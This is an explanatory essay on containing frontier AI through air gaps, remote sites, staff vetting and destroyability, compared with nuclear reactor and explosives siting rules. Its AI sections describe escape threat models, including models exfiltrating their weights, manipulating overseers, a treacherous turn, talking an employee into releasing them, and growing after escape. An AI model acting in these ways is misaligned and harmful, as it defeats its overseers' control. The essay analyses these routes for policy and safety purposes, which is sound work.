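# Physical isolation and remote siting as a way to contain frontier AI

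## What is proposed and which dangers it is meant to reduce

Physical isolation means keeping frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in guarded facilities whose computers have no connection to outside networks. Remote siting means placing such a facility far from population centres. Some writers propose combining the two, so that companies or governments would build the strongest systems only at a closed, remote site, which the people in charge could shut down or wreck in an emergency. These proposals do not cover specialised systems, such as a program that reads medical scans.

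The idea comes from older industries, which use walls, guards or empty land to separate the public from reactors, explosives works and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Whether these measures would work for AI depends on what an AI facility holds and how its contents could get out.

### What the facility holds

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, specialised chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights little by little until the model performs well. This requires an industrial-scale facility. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips, which cost billions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* on the website If Anyone Builds It. Running a finished model for users, known as deployment, takes far less hardware per copy.

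A trained model is stored as a file of weights. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) assumed that the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, fill about 175 gigabytes, which can be sent over a mobile connection or carried on a flash drive. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

Suitable hardware is also becoming easier to find. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, points out that better algorithms let existing data centres run stronger models without new construction. It gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that may have cost around $43,000 to train; an equivalent now costs about $73. A site can therefore guard its own chips perfectly and still fail to contain a model, because the model can run on chips elsewhere.

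An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a facility's computers and outside networks, though people use the term loosely. The forum comment *burkam's shortform* describes an imaginary island nation with an "airgapped cluster" that might receive information through a firewalled internet link. A firewall filters traffic but leaves the connection in place, so a cluster with such a link is not air-gapped.

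### What could go wrong inside

One worry is that somebody steals or misuses a dangerous model. Another is loss of control, when people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. A House of Lords Library briefing repeats a warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

A model can be dangerous before a company sells it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examined a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. A thief could steal the weights of a model used only inside the project, or the project's own developers could misuse it. A sufficiently powerful model could also copy its weights off the project's hardware during training, manipulate the people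 overseeing it, or speed up AI research until nobody could follow what was happening.

That timing explains why isolation proposals begin with training. If the danger began only at release, an inspection the day before would be enough. Isolation is not the only response to this danger. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends seven safety features, including mandatory reporting, rules for pausing and a board with power to block training runs, none of which concerns the facility's location.

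### The Island, MAGIC and the nuclear plant

The best-known version came from an April 2023 Financial Times essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies and co-author of the annual State of AI Report. Longreads, in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), summarised most of the essay as a plea for companies to slow down, cooperate, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its most concrete suggestion is the Island, a single air-gapped and heavily secured facility where researchers would attempt to build "God-like" systems. Governments would outlaw such attempts elsewhere, and a system could leave for commercial use only after its builders had proved it safe.

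The island is a figure of speech. *Why Creating an 'Island' for God-Like AI Might Not Be the Best Approach* (2023), an anonymous critique, describes it as a metaphorical place for supervised experiments. The proposal relies on a ban on rivals and a test that systems must pass before they leave, and a remote location would strengthen neither. Two months after Hogarth's essay appeared, the British government appointed him to chair its AI taskforce, so the idea came from someone the government listened to.

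In October 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis made a similar proposal, with more detail about the institution, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would share the benefits. Members would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10^24 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). Cloud-computing providers would enforce the ban, and members would lower the threshold as algorithms improved. The 2023 US executive order that Hastings-Woodhouse describes set a threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^26, and required only reporting above it.

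Inside the facility, the consortium would start with models about as capable as those of 2023 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If the proof failed, work would stop. Hausenloy and colleagues want constant oversight during training and a way to abort the run, rather than testing the finished system, because a model might improve rapidly while it is being trained.

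The proposed security resembles that of a weapons laboratory. Sensitive computers would have no link to external networks. The facility would be physically isolated, patrolled by guards and monitored by video, and staff would pass biometric checks at the doors. Each scientist would see only part of the work, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private life, and risk prison for disclosing secrets. *Taking control* (2023), which also argues for MAGIC, lists closed-off facilities, an isolated network, staff clearances, regular vulnerability testing and strict access policies.

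That list does not include remoteness. Hausenloy and colleagues ask for a "geopolitically and geographically neutral and secure location", but their example is Singapore, one of the most densely populated countries on Earth. They favour it for its technical expertise, its political stability and its good relations with both Washington and Beijing, so whatever protection they expect from the site does not depend on distance from people.

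Hausenloy and colleagues say that researchers need not move to one site, since they can work remotely. This conflicts with the air gap, which rules out the outside connection that a researcher in another city would need to work on the model. They would also accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would avoid a single scientific bottleneck but create more places from which a copy of the model could leave. They admit that this would weaken security and control.

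Hausenloy and colleagues sketch MAGIC as one possible end state and leave aside whether states would ever agree to it. Some advocates have since moved from confining frontier AI development to stopping it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that an international body sort sensitive AI research into controlled and prohibited categories. Miotti, who was the corresponding author of the MAGIC paper, called for a ban three years later in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

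Alexey Turchin's design came before the Island and MAGIC, and it draws the most explicitly on nuclear engineering. Turchin collected more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and arranged them in levels, like the successive defences of a nuclear power station.

| Level | In a nuclear plant | In an AI facility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reactor design that resists a runaway chain reaction | Goals and architecture that fail safely |
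| 2 | Detectors that register a surge in neutrons and trigger emergency rods | Limits on self-improvement, and circuit breakers that stop the model at signs of disobedience |
| 3 | Barriers that hold radioactive material in | Isolation from the outside world |
| 4 | An evacuated zone around the plant, and iodine tablets for residents | Attempts to stop an AI that has already escaped |

The proposal relies mostly on the second level, which is aimed at the "treacherous turn", the moment at which an AI begins to work against its owners. Turchin hopes to catch the model in the brief interval after it has formed this intention and before it has learned to hide it. Isolation is a fallback, and Turchin writes that by the time anyone needs it, the project has most likely failed already. The box may then have something like a 10 per cent chance of stopping a hostile system.

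The argument for using many layers is that they are unlikely to all fail together. If four layers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000 (0.1⁴). Even weak measures help if there are enough of them. Thirty independent measures, each with a 90 per cent chance of failing, all fail together only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042).

The 4 per cent figure assumes that the measures fail independently. Turchin reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, that a sufficiently capable agent can get through every stage, so the small probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. The same problem arises in a more ordinary case, when an operator whom the model has won over switches off an alarm and carries out a disk, so that two measures fail from one cause. The figure is best read as an illustration of what a designer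 would gain if the measures could be made independent.

Turchin applies the same reasoning to how often people use the system. If each question put to a confined AI carries a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 questions safely is about 90 per cent (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). For a million questions it is practically zero. A sealed research instrument might be asked few enough questions to keep the total risk acceptable, but a public chatbot would exceed that number almost at once, so a design that relies on rare use offers little to a company that wants to serve the public.

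Turchin describes the scheme's limits by comparing AI systems to human teams. A system about as capable as ten people working together might be useful and still containable, while one equivalent to more than a thousand would break most of the defences. Turchin calls the lower figure an intuitive bet and gives no firmer basis for the upper one.

### Four measures in one package

These designs combine four measures: distance from people, disconnection from networks, control of staff and visitors, and destroyability, which is the ability to quickly and permanently disable a facility and the AI it holds. Each measure can be used without the others and has its own drawbacks, though the combination seems natural because secret weapons sites often have all four.

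Remote siting, network isolation and on-site security are separate measures, and a developer can adopt one without the others. A data centre in a desert can be isolated only by distance and still serve the whole internet. An air-gapped computer room can be in a basement in a capital city, as the Singapore suggestion implies. A company can vet every engineer and search every bag while its model answers questions from people all over the world.

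A remote site is also neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to destroy an AI. Turchin lists an explosive charge and an electromagnetic pulse among the ways to turn an AI off, and neither requires a remote site, although neighbours would probably object to the explosive. A remote site with its own generators may be harder to shut down than one in a city. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that on-site backup power had kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

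A regulator therefore learns very little if a developer calls a site "isolated" without saying which of the four it has, because the word could mean only that the site has a long access road.

### Five ways out

An escape pathway is a route by which harm, a copy of the model, or the model's influence can leave the site. Five of these pathways matter when judging a facility.

1. A network connection. A person or the model itself can send weights, commands or messages over any link to the outside. Some links are accidental: Turchin notes that cellular networks now reach almost everywhere, and that researchers have made computers leak data through stray radio signals.
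2. An insider, meaning a person with authorised access who causes harm by intent, error, coercion or persuasion. Error is enough. Turchin's example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that entered Iran's infrastructure on a flash drive.
3. Theft by outsiders, whether hackers, spies or burglars. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that private companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help.
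4. Authorised release of the model or its outputs. Here nobody breaks a rule. The managers decide to sell access, hand the model to a partner or publish what it has produced.
5. Physical damage to neighbours, through a fire or explosion at the site or an attack on it.

A confined AI could escape by persuading a loyal employee to let it out. Yudkowsky ran role-playing experiments in which one person played a confined AI and tried, through text alone, to talk another into releasing it. Turchin takes them to show that even a mind of human ability can escape this way. The evidence is thin, since Yudkowsky kept the conversations private and the "AI" was a person with a human's sense of what persuades people. Still, the experiments show that a text channel can be enough, and every useful facility needs some channel for its staff to read what the model writes.

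Authorised release is the easiest of the five to overlook, and the proposals build it in. MAGIC is meant to distribute benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines and later perhaps including the controllable general systems themselves, which member states would deploy. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise part of the danger. If the consortium published a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, others could apply the method to the largest models and make them far stronger. They therefore want the consortium to vet all research before sharing it, even with member countries. But a committee would make those decisions, and physical isolation cannot correct its mistakes. The opposite policy is to let nothing out, but Turchin says a very effectively isolated AI could do little beyond solving abstract mathematical problems.

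Remote siting could protect neighbours if a data centre were physically damaged. A data centre contains no uranium or pathogens, and its own hazards are those of a large electrical plant with fuel and batteries on site. The graver risk is an attack. Brookings, in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that states deter one another by threatening to disable dangerous AI projects, chiefly through cyberattack. If an attacker used missiles instead, people living nearby would be in danger.

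### What distance can and cannot weaken

Distance weakens physical hazards because each begins with a limited amount of energy or material, which then spreads out. Radiant heat from a fire spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so a person twice as far away receives roughly a quarter as much. A blast wave loses pressure as it expands. Smoke and radioactive dust mix with more air as they travel, and some of the particles settle on the way. At some radius the remainder is too weak to hurt anyone, and a regulator can set a boundary there.

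An evacuated zone around a reactor protects the people outside it, but a zone of the same size around a data centre gives them no protection from an AI whose weights have already been copied elsewhere. Weights that arrive on a server 10,000 kilometres away are identical to the originals, and their new holder can easily make a thousand more copies. Turchin notes that the nuclear analogy fails here, because contamination diminishes with distance and time, whereas an escaped AI grows as it acquires resources.

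Messages also have the same content wherever someone reads them, whether they contain an argument that misleads a minister or instructions for making a weapon.

In the MAGIC paper, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as proof that a secret can be kept. At its peak 130,000 people worked on it, and the military concealed its nature from 1942 to 1946. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos, a laboratory that the army had put on a remote plateau in New Mexico partly for secrecy. The remote site would have protected a city from an accidental explosion, but it did not stop someone who worked there from leaking the designs.

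Distance does have some indirect effects on the flow of information. A remote site has fewer stray networks within reach, and its guards can see strangers approaching from further away. Turchin considers the extreme cases of an AI on the Moon, where there is no accidental internet access, or on Mars, where the signal delay would prevent quick access to any website. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, whereas a signal in an optical fibre travels halfway round the globe in about a tenth of a second, so no site on Earth is remote enough to cause a comparable delay. A remote location on Earth can make an air gap or a guarded perimeter somewhat easier to maintain, but the air gap and the guards would still provide most of the protection.

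An assessment of any proposed facility should therefore estimate how much risk each measure removes, and from which pathway. An air gap might nearly eliminate the risk from the network route, but it would not reduce the risk from an authorised sale. Staff vetting addresses the risk from insiders but does not protect people living beside the fuel tanks. For distance, it makes sense to start with physical damage to neighbours, because nuclear regulators have spent decades deciding how many kilometres are enough.

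## How nuclear regulators set distances and why the distances shrank

Nuclear regulators have a method for calculating how far a reactor should be from the nearest town, based on the reactor's size. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced it in 1975, published its method and assumptions in 1962. Anyone can use them to calculate how much protection a mile of land provides and what an operator can build to get the same protection on a smaller site.

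Before that, siting was largely a matter of judgement. In 1950 a committee of AEC advisers was alarmed that a runaway reaction in the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, might be more violent than anyone had imagined, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A book review from the American Nuclear Society describes early siting as too ad hoc to be called a "policy". The AEC approved the Indian Point 1 reactor only 30 miles from New York City because it trusted the containment building, the sealed structure around a reactor that holds in whatever escapes from the fuel.

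### Three boundaries and one accident

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), known as Part 100, told applicants to assume a serious accident and draw three boundaries around the reactor.

- The exclusion area is land on which the operator controls all activity. People may not normally live there, though a road or railway may cross it. Someone who stood at its edge for the first two hours of the accident must receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid.
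- The low population zone surrounds the exclusion area. People live there, but few enough that the authorities could probably evacuate or shelter them in time. The same dose limits apply at its outer edge, this time to someone who stays until the whole radioactive cloud has passed.
- The population centre distance runs from the reactor to the nearest edge of a town of more than about 25,000 people. It must be at least one and a third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone, and may need to be longer for a very large city.

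A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological harm. Hase (2025), in *Methodology for Evaluating Non-LWR Risk Metrics and Optimizing the Exclusion Area Boundary*, puts the threshold for rapid death at about 100 rem to the whole body. A dose of 350 to 400 rem kills about half of those exposed if they get little medical care. The thyroid has its own limit because it collects radioactive iodine. The AEC took the 25 rem figure from the dose that a radiation worker might receive once in a lifetime in an emergency. It stressed that both limits were reference values for comparing sites, not acceptable doses for the public.

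The AEC used the factor of one and a third to give cities some extra protection, because accidents worse than the assumed one were conceivable and evacuating a city might not be feasible. It did not derive the factor from physics, but tried it on several projects and found that it roughly served the purpose.

The assumed accident is called the maximum credible accident, meaning the worst one that reviewers consider believable. For a water-cooled reactor, they usually assumed that a main cooling pipe breaks completely, the water flashes to steam, the fuel melts, and part of its radioactive content escapes into the containment building. They also assumed that the building stays intact and leaks slowly. The whole calculation depends on that last assumption, which regulators could make because they had to consider only accidents they found credible.

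### From megawatts to miles

A companion document, *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (Technical Information Document 14844), gives the arithmetic. In it, DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962) assumed that the melted fuel releases all of its noble gases (such as xenon), half of its halogens (chiefly iodine) and 1 per cent of its solids into the building. Together these make up about 15 per cent of the radioactivity from the split atoms in the core.

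For the low population zone, the dose to the thyroid from inhaled iodine sets the limit. The amount of iodine that a person breathes in is

R × Q ÷ (π × u × σy × σz)

where R is the breathing rate, Q is the amount of iodine that leaks from the building, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz describe how far the cloud has spread sideways and upwards. Both spreads grow with the distance d as d^0.75, so their product grows as d^1.5. At four times the distance, the cloud is eight times as dilute.

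The steps for a reactor that produces 1,500 megawatts of heat are as follows.

1. After long operation the core holds about 25,100 curies of iodine-131 per megawatt, or nearly 38 million curies in all. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.)
2. Half of this escapes into the building, and half of what escapes sticks to walls and equipment. About 9.4 million curies stay in the air.
3. The building leaks 0.1 per cent of its contents per day. Since iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, most of it decays indoors. Only about 1.15 per cent gets out, which is 108,000 curies.
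4. The wind carries the leak in a straight line at one metre per second, in stable air that mixes poorly. A person 10 kilometres away in the centre of the cloud's path receives about 840 rem to the thyroid from iodine-131, and the other forms of iodine raise this to roughly 920.
5. That is about three times the limit of 300 rem. To make the cloud three times as dilute, the boundary must move out by a factor of 3^(2/3), or about 2.1, to 21 kilometres.

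DiNunno and colleagues give 13.3 miles, which is 21.4 kilometres. Multiplying by one and a third gives 17.7 miles to the nearest large town. Their results for four sizes of reactor, in miles, are:

| Heat output (megawatts) | Exclusion area | Low population zone | Population centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| 1,500 | 0.88 | 13.3 | 17.7 |

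Later power reactors were about twice as large as the biggest in the table. If the same scaling holds, a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need an exclusion area of 1.4 miles, a low population zone of 21 miles and a population centre distance of 28 miles.

Many of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The calculation assumes that the wind never changes direction, although a shift over several days could cut the dose by a factor of 2 to 50. It assumes that the leak never slows, although the pressure driving it would fall as steam condensed. It also assumes weather that most sites have no more than a quarter of the time. DiNunno and colleagues also list ways the calculation could understate the danger. The release into the building could in theory be six times as large as assumed overall, and 99 times as large for the long-lived solids. If the building failed at the outset,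 the consequences would grow by "many orders of magnitude".

DiNunno and colleagues checked the method against 15 reactors already proposed or approved. Four had a smaller exclusion area than the formula called for, and two had a large town closer than it allowed. The rest met it, many with room to spare. However, they had chosen their assumptions to produce distances "generally consistent with current siting practices", so the agreement is limited evidence for the method and does not prove that the existing judgement was safe. The formula was still useful because it put that judgement into a form that people could check and argue with.

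### What a tighter building is worth

An engineered safeguard is a barrier or system built to limit a release at its source. The 1962 formula can show how much land such a safeguard replaces.

If the 1,500-megawatt reactor's building leaked 0.01 per cent per day instead of 0.1, the dose at every point would fall by a factor of ten, and the low population zone would shrink by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, from 13.3 miles to 2.9. DiNunno and colleagues left filters, and water sprays that wash iodine out of the air, out of their calculation, but estimated that these could cut the dose by a factor of 10 to 1,000. A thousandfold cut would shorten the iodine distance a hundredfold, from 13.3 miles to about 700 feet. Other hazards, such as radiation shining directly through the walls, would then set the boundary.

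By the same arithmetic, nearly all of the airborne iodine-131 would escape without the building, rather than 1.15 per cent, so the dose would be 87 times as high. The distance would be about 20 times as long, or some 260 miles, which is far beyond the range in which the formula can be trusted. The building makes an even larger difference in the first two hours, the period that matters at the edge of the exclusion area, when an intact one lets out only one part in 12,000.

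Small changes in the assumptions also move the boundary. Later guidance let applicants assume that the leak rate halves after the first 24 hours, according to Belles, Flanagan and colleagues (2019), in *Advanced Reactor Siting Policy Considerations*. This shrinks the low population zone in the 1962 example from 13.3 miles to about 9, with the reactor, the building, the dose limit and everything else unchanged.

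When the AEC published a draft of its siting rule in 1961, it attached a sample calculation. Many commenters, including some from industry, objected that fixed numbers made the rule inflexible, and that the sample put too much weight on isolation and left too little room for engineered safeguards to replace it later. The AEC took the numbers out of the regulation and issued them separately as guidance. Under the final rule, a site with poor physical characteristics may still be acceptable if the design compensates for them.

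In the rule, the AEC still kept its policy of siting reactors away from dense populations. For novel designs, it asked for extra isolation or extra engineering to make up for the lack of experience. The AEC expected that plants then in operation would eventually show how far safeguards could replace distance, but one company did not wait for the results.

### A reactor in Queens

On 10 December 1962, eight months after the rule appeared, the utility Consolidated Edison applied to build the world's largest nuclear plant at Ravenswood, in the New York City borough of Queens, as the History News Network's *New York’s Nuclear Future That Might Have Been* recounts. Its capacity would have been 1,000 megawatts, more than all the country's other nuclear plants combined.

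Consolidated Edison chose Ravenswood mainly for commercial reasons. Its power lines met there, and Urban Omnibus' *A Question About Tomorrow* quotes a writer of the time who called the plan a "simple business proposition". Time's *Nuclear energy atoms downtown* pointed out that a plant close to its customers needs no long and costly transmission lines. Time also reported that millions of people lived within a few miles of the site. Consolidated Edison proposed to protect them with elaborate safeguards, including a 627-ton steel pressure shell.

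Opponents could cite the AEC's own figures against the site. The Long Island Press' *Fight for a green nuclear free Long Island continues* (2022) reports that in 1963 a local newspaper quoted an AEC document under which a reactor like this one should be 13.7 miles from the nearest densely populated place. That distance is the table's entry for 1,000 megawatts of heat. A plant's advertised capacity normally refers to electricity, and a water-cooled reactor produces about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so the formula would have called for closer to 28 miles. The site was far too close by either figure, and only very large credit for safeguards could have justified it.

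In December 1963 Consolidated Edison offered to add more safeguards, but on 6 January 1964 it withdrew the application. Electricity Forum's *Con Ed's vision of a nuclear future* reports that the company said it withdrew because it had arranged to buy hydroelectric power from Canada, and insisted that public opposition had nothing to do with the decision. The Long Island Press article says the company dropped the project because of a City Council bill to ban nuclear plants within city limits, although the bill failed to pass. Because the company withdrew, the AEC never had to rule on whether engineering could replace distance altogether. The company was evidently still interested in the idea, since in 1968 it floated a plan for an underground reactor in the city.

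### Large accidents and small ones

In 1982, twenty years after the siting rule, Sandia National Laboratories studied how well empty land around a reactor protects people. It dropped the assumption that the containment building would hold, and assumed instead that a severe accident would release 45 per cent of the core's iodine-131 and 65 per cent of its caesium-137. According to Belles and colleagues' summary, an exclusion zone would do little to reduce early deaths and injuries in a very large accident unless the zone was itself very large, but a zone of one to two miles could reduce them significantly in a smaller accident.

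Under the dispersal formula, the benefit of clearing land around a reactor depends on how far a lethal dose would reach. Clearing the first mile prevents most of the deaths if the dose falls below the lethal level at one and a half miles, but if the release is lethal at five miles, it protects only the people who would have lived in that first mile.

*Evaluation of Population Density and Distribution Criteria in Nuclear Power Plant Siting* (Young, 1994) describes how the 1982 study measured the effect of location by modeling the same reactor and the same severe accident at each of 91 American sites. The study used the same release, emergency response and representative weather record for every site, so the results differed only because of where people lived. Average early deaths ranged from 0.4 at the best site to 970 at the worst, and later cancer deaths ranged from 230 to 8,100. Remoteness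 therefore matters a great deal in the worst accidents, even though a small exclusion area does not.

Early deaths vary far more from site to site than cancers do because they happen close to the plant, where sites differ most. Cancers occur over a much wider area, so those differences partly even out.

The 1982 study found that a small exclusion zone with prompt evacuation works much better than a large zone without it. Evacuation depends on roads, warnings and the local police, so a remote site with a single access road may lose some of the advantage of its low population.

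Accidents have confirmed how far a large release can travel. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no Western-style containment building. The Soviet authorities evacuated the area within 30 kilometres. Rain deposited enough radioactive caesium on British hills, more than 2,000 kilometres away, that the British government restricted sheep sales from some farms until 2012. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors melted down after a tsunami knocked out their power supplies. Japan evacuated the area within 20 kilometres, and later the village of Iitate, about 40 kilometres to the north-west, because wind had carried fallout there.

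The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima fell outside the assumptions of 1962. In the AEC's example, the thyroid dose from iodine determines the long distances, and only 1 per cent of the solids, the group that includes caesium, leaves the fuel. After both accidents, caesium on the ground kept people away for years. The 1962 rule did cover one feature of Fukushima, an accident involving several reactors. If an accident in one reactor could affect the safety of others at the site, the applicant had to assume that all of them released their radioactivity at once.

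### People per square mile

Distance to a single town is a poor measure of how many people live in between, so the NRC also looks at population density. Its guidance for large reactors uses a figure of 500 people per square mile. In the early 1990s it proposed to make this figure binding, averaged over any radius out to 30 miles, with a ceiling of 1,000 during the plant's 40-year lifetime. It chose 30 miles because a severe accident could contaminate land that far away badly enough to make it unusable for a long time. The proposal also set an exclusion area of 0.4 miles for new reactors, down from the 1.4 miles that the 1962 scaling gives for a reactor of 3,000 megawatts.

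Young found that ten sites with operating reactors would have failed the density test. A density of 500 per square mile allows about 157,000 people within ten miles, and the test would have treated a site the same whether they were spread evenly or lived mostly at the far edge. This was a flaw because, in Young's model of an existing type of reactor, the risk of early death fell a hundredfold between 0.4 and 3.5 miles and reached zero beyond ten. In the 1982 study's tests of imaginary populations, the three arrangements with the fewest early deaths had large population centres within 17 miles of the reactor, but early deaths were low because the land closest to the plant was empty.

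Young also could not derive the number 500 from the NRC's safety goals, which limit the average risk to an individual. For a person living within a mile of the plant, for example, the chance of early death from an accident should be below 5 in 10 million per year. If the population doubles, the expected number of deaths doubles too, but each person's risk stays the same, so the plant still meets the goal. Limiting the number of people at risk requires a separate decision about how bad a single accident may be for society as a whole. Young noted that the Dutch and Hong Kong governments had made such decisions for hazardous plants, but the United States had not.

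The number remained guidance. Under the regulation for conventional reactors in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its rules), reactors should be away from very densely populated centres, and low population density is generally preferred.

In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules that NRC (2026) presents as the first new framework for licensing reactors in decades. It took effect on 29 April, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications*. The eCFR's *Siting Requirements* keeps the exclusion area, the low population zone and the 25 rem limit, now expressed as a single measure that combines doses to different organs. An applicant can still satisfy the rule with a population centre distance of one and a third times the radius of the low population zone, but the NRC may now also accept a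 closer or more densely populated site after comparing the risks to society with the benefits.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to offer the same route to reactors licensed under the older rules, while keeping its preference for sites with low population density. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* says guidance for the assessments is still to come. The public had until 31 August to comment (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal was apparently not final by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a narrower rule on reusing government test data as the first major change finalised under the president's order to speed up licensing.

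### Better engineering or commercial need

Regulators may have allowed shorter distances because they had learned more. The AEC of 1962 had little operating experience and few data on how reliable safety systems were. Research after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, produced better estimates of what escapes from damaged fuel, and Belles and colleagues note that even those early models tended to overestimate releases. Some newer designs also hold less radioactive material and can cool themselves without pumps. For one gas-cooled design, Hase calculated that the exclusion boundary could shrink from 425 metres to just under 50 and still meet the safety goals. This is a paper study of a single design, but the result is consistent with the formula, which requires less distance for a smaller release. In Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), NRC chairman Ho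 Nieh similarly argued for Part 53 on the grounds that regulators wrote the old rules when they knew less and had weaker analytical tools.

The other reading is that companies wanted sites near their customers and pressed for rules that allowed them. The American Nuclear Society's review says that the electric industry argued strongly for plants near the cities that used the power, and that its leaders opposed the exclusion area when the AEC proposed one in 1959. Utilities had to buy that land, so, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, they pressed reactor manufacturers to add engineered safeguards that would shrink the area. Money still matters today. The NRC estimates that its July 2026 package, of which siting is a small part, would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), lists sites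 closer to customers or industrial plants among the benefits of Part 53, and mentions fast-growing demand for energy.

These explanations are compatible. Companies kept asking for shorter distances for commercial reasons, and regulators could sometimes agree because a leak-tight building and a working filter reduce the dose, whatever the owner's motive for installing them. The whole-body limit at the boundary has also stayed at 25 rem since 1962, so regulators did not shorten the distances just by raising the permitted dose.

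Ravenswood fits the commercial reading better, since the company applied before the AEC had the operating experience it was waiting for. Part 53 is a mixed case. Orrick attributes the new siting route to advanced reactors' smaller size and lower chance of a release, which is an engineering argument. But the rule's text does not reserve the route for small reactors, and the NRC says the rule can be used for any type of reactor. Weighing benefits against risks also differs from crediting a better filter, because a filter lowers the dose, while a benefit such as cheaper electricity only gives a reason to accept the remaining risk.

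Each time regulators accept safety equipment in place of distance, they take on a risk that the standard calculation leaves out. Distance still protects people when the power fails, but sprays, filters and cooling systems may all stop working in the same accident. By then a town may have grown up near the plant, and it cannot easily be moved.

### What the arithmetic requires

The method works because regulators know three things about a reactor.

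Nuclear regulators know how much radioactive material a reactor can hold. The inventory depends on the power level and the time in operation, so even a disastrous release has an upper limit, and whatever leaks out is no longer in the core. Regulators can also estimate the harm, because a dose in rem has a known relation to illness and death. And they know roughly how the material spreads, since a cloud thins as it travels and short-lived isotopes decay on the way. From these three things, they can pick a dose limit and calculate the distance needed to stay within it.

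A regulator could use the same method to calculate the distance needed between an AI data centre's fuel tanks and the nearest houses. The regulator could not use it for a stolen or escaped model, which can do as much harm far away as nearby, because no unit of harm corresponds to the rem and no one could enter a value for Q.

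## How explosives and chemical plants are kept apart from people

Explosives stores and chemical plants also need distance from their neighbours, and regulators set it by simpler methods than the dose calculations for reactors. For explosives, a quantity-distance rule sets the minimum distance to the nearest house or road, based mainly on the weight of explosives in the building. British regulators estimate how likely an accident is to harm a person at each point around a chemical plant, and advise against building homes or schools where the risk is too high.

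### The cube-root rule

The US armed forces use the formula

D = K × W^(1/3)

where D is the distance in feet, W is the weight of explosive in pounds, and K is a factor that depends on how much risk the people at that distance may bear. The current values are in the US Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025). For a store of 100,000 pounds near inhabited buildings, K is 40. The cube root of 100,000 is about 46.4, so the nearest house must be at least 1,857 feet away, or roughly a third of a mile.

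The cube root arises because a blast wave spreads its energy through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. Eight times as much explosive therefore produces the same pressure at twice the distance. If K stays the same, doubling the distance allows eight times the quantity, or 800,000 pounds at 3,714 feet.

The standard actually allows only about half of that. K rises with the size of the store and reaches 50 at 250,000 pounds, because a larger explosion pushes on a building for longer and does more damage at the same peak pressure. With K at 50, a distance of 3,714 feet permits about 410,000 pounds. The standard also limits an earth-covered magazine (a storage building under a mound of soil) to 500,000 pounds of anything except certain liquids, however much empty land surrounds it.

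The choice of K is a decision about how much harm to accept. For 100,000 pounds, the main values work out as follows.

| K | Distance (feet) | Peak pressure (pounds per square inch) | Expected effects | Typical use of the land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 278 | 27 | Ordinary buildings collapse and people die | Another explosives store, behind a barricade |
| 18 | 835 | 3.5 | Damage costs about half a building's value, with serious injuries possible | Other buildings in the same explosives works |
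| 24 | 1,114 | 2.3 | Damage costs about a fifth of a building's value | Roads with light or medium traffic |
| 40 | 1,857 | 1.2 | Damage costs about 5 per cent of a building's value, and broken glass may injure people | Homes, offices and busy roads |

Even the distance in the last row does not guarantee safety. At K = 40, between 85 and 100 per cent of typical windows facing the explosion would break. The risk to windows nearly disappears at K = 328, but for 100,000 pounds of explosives that is almost three miles. The Department of Defense accepts broken windows so that the site can be much smaller.

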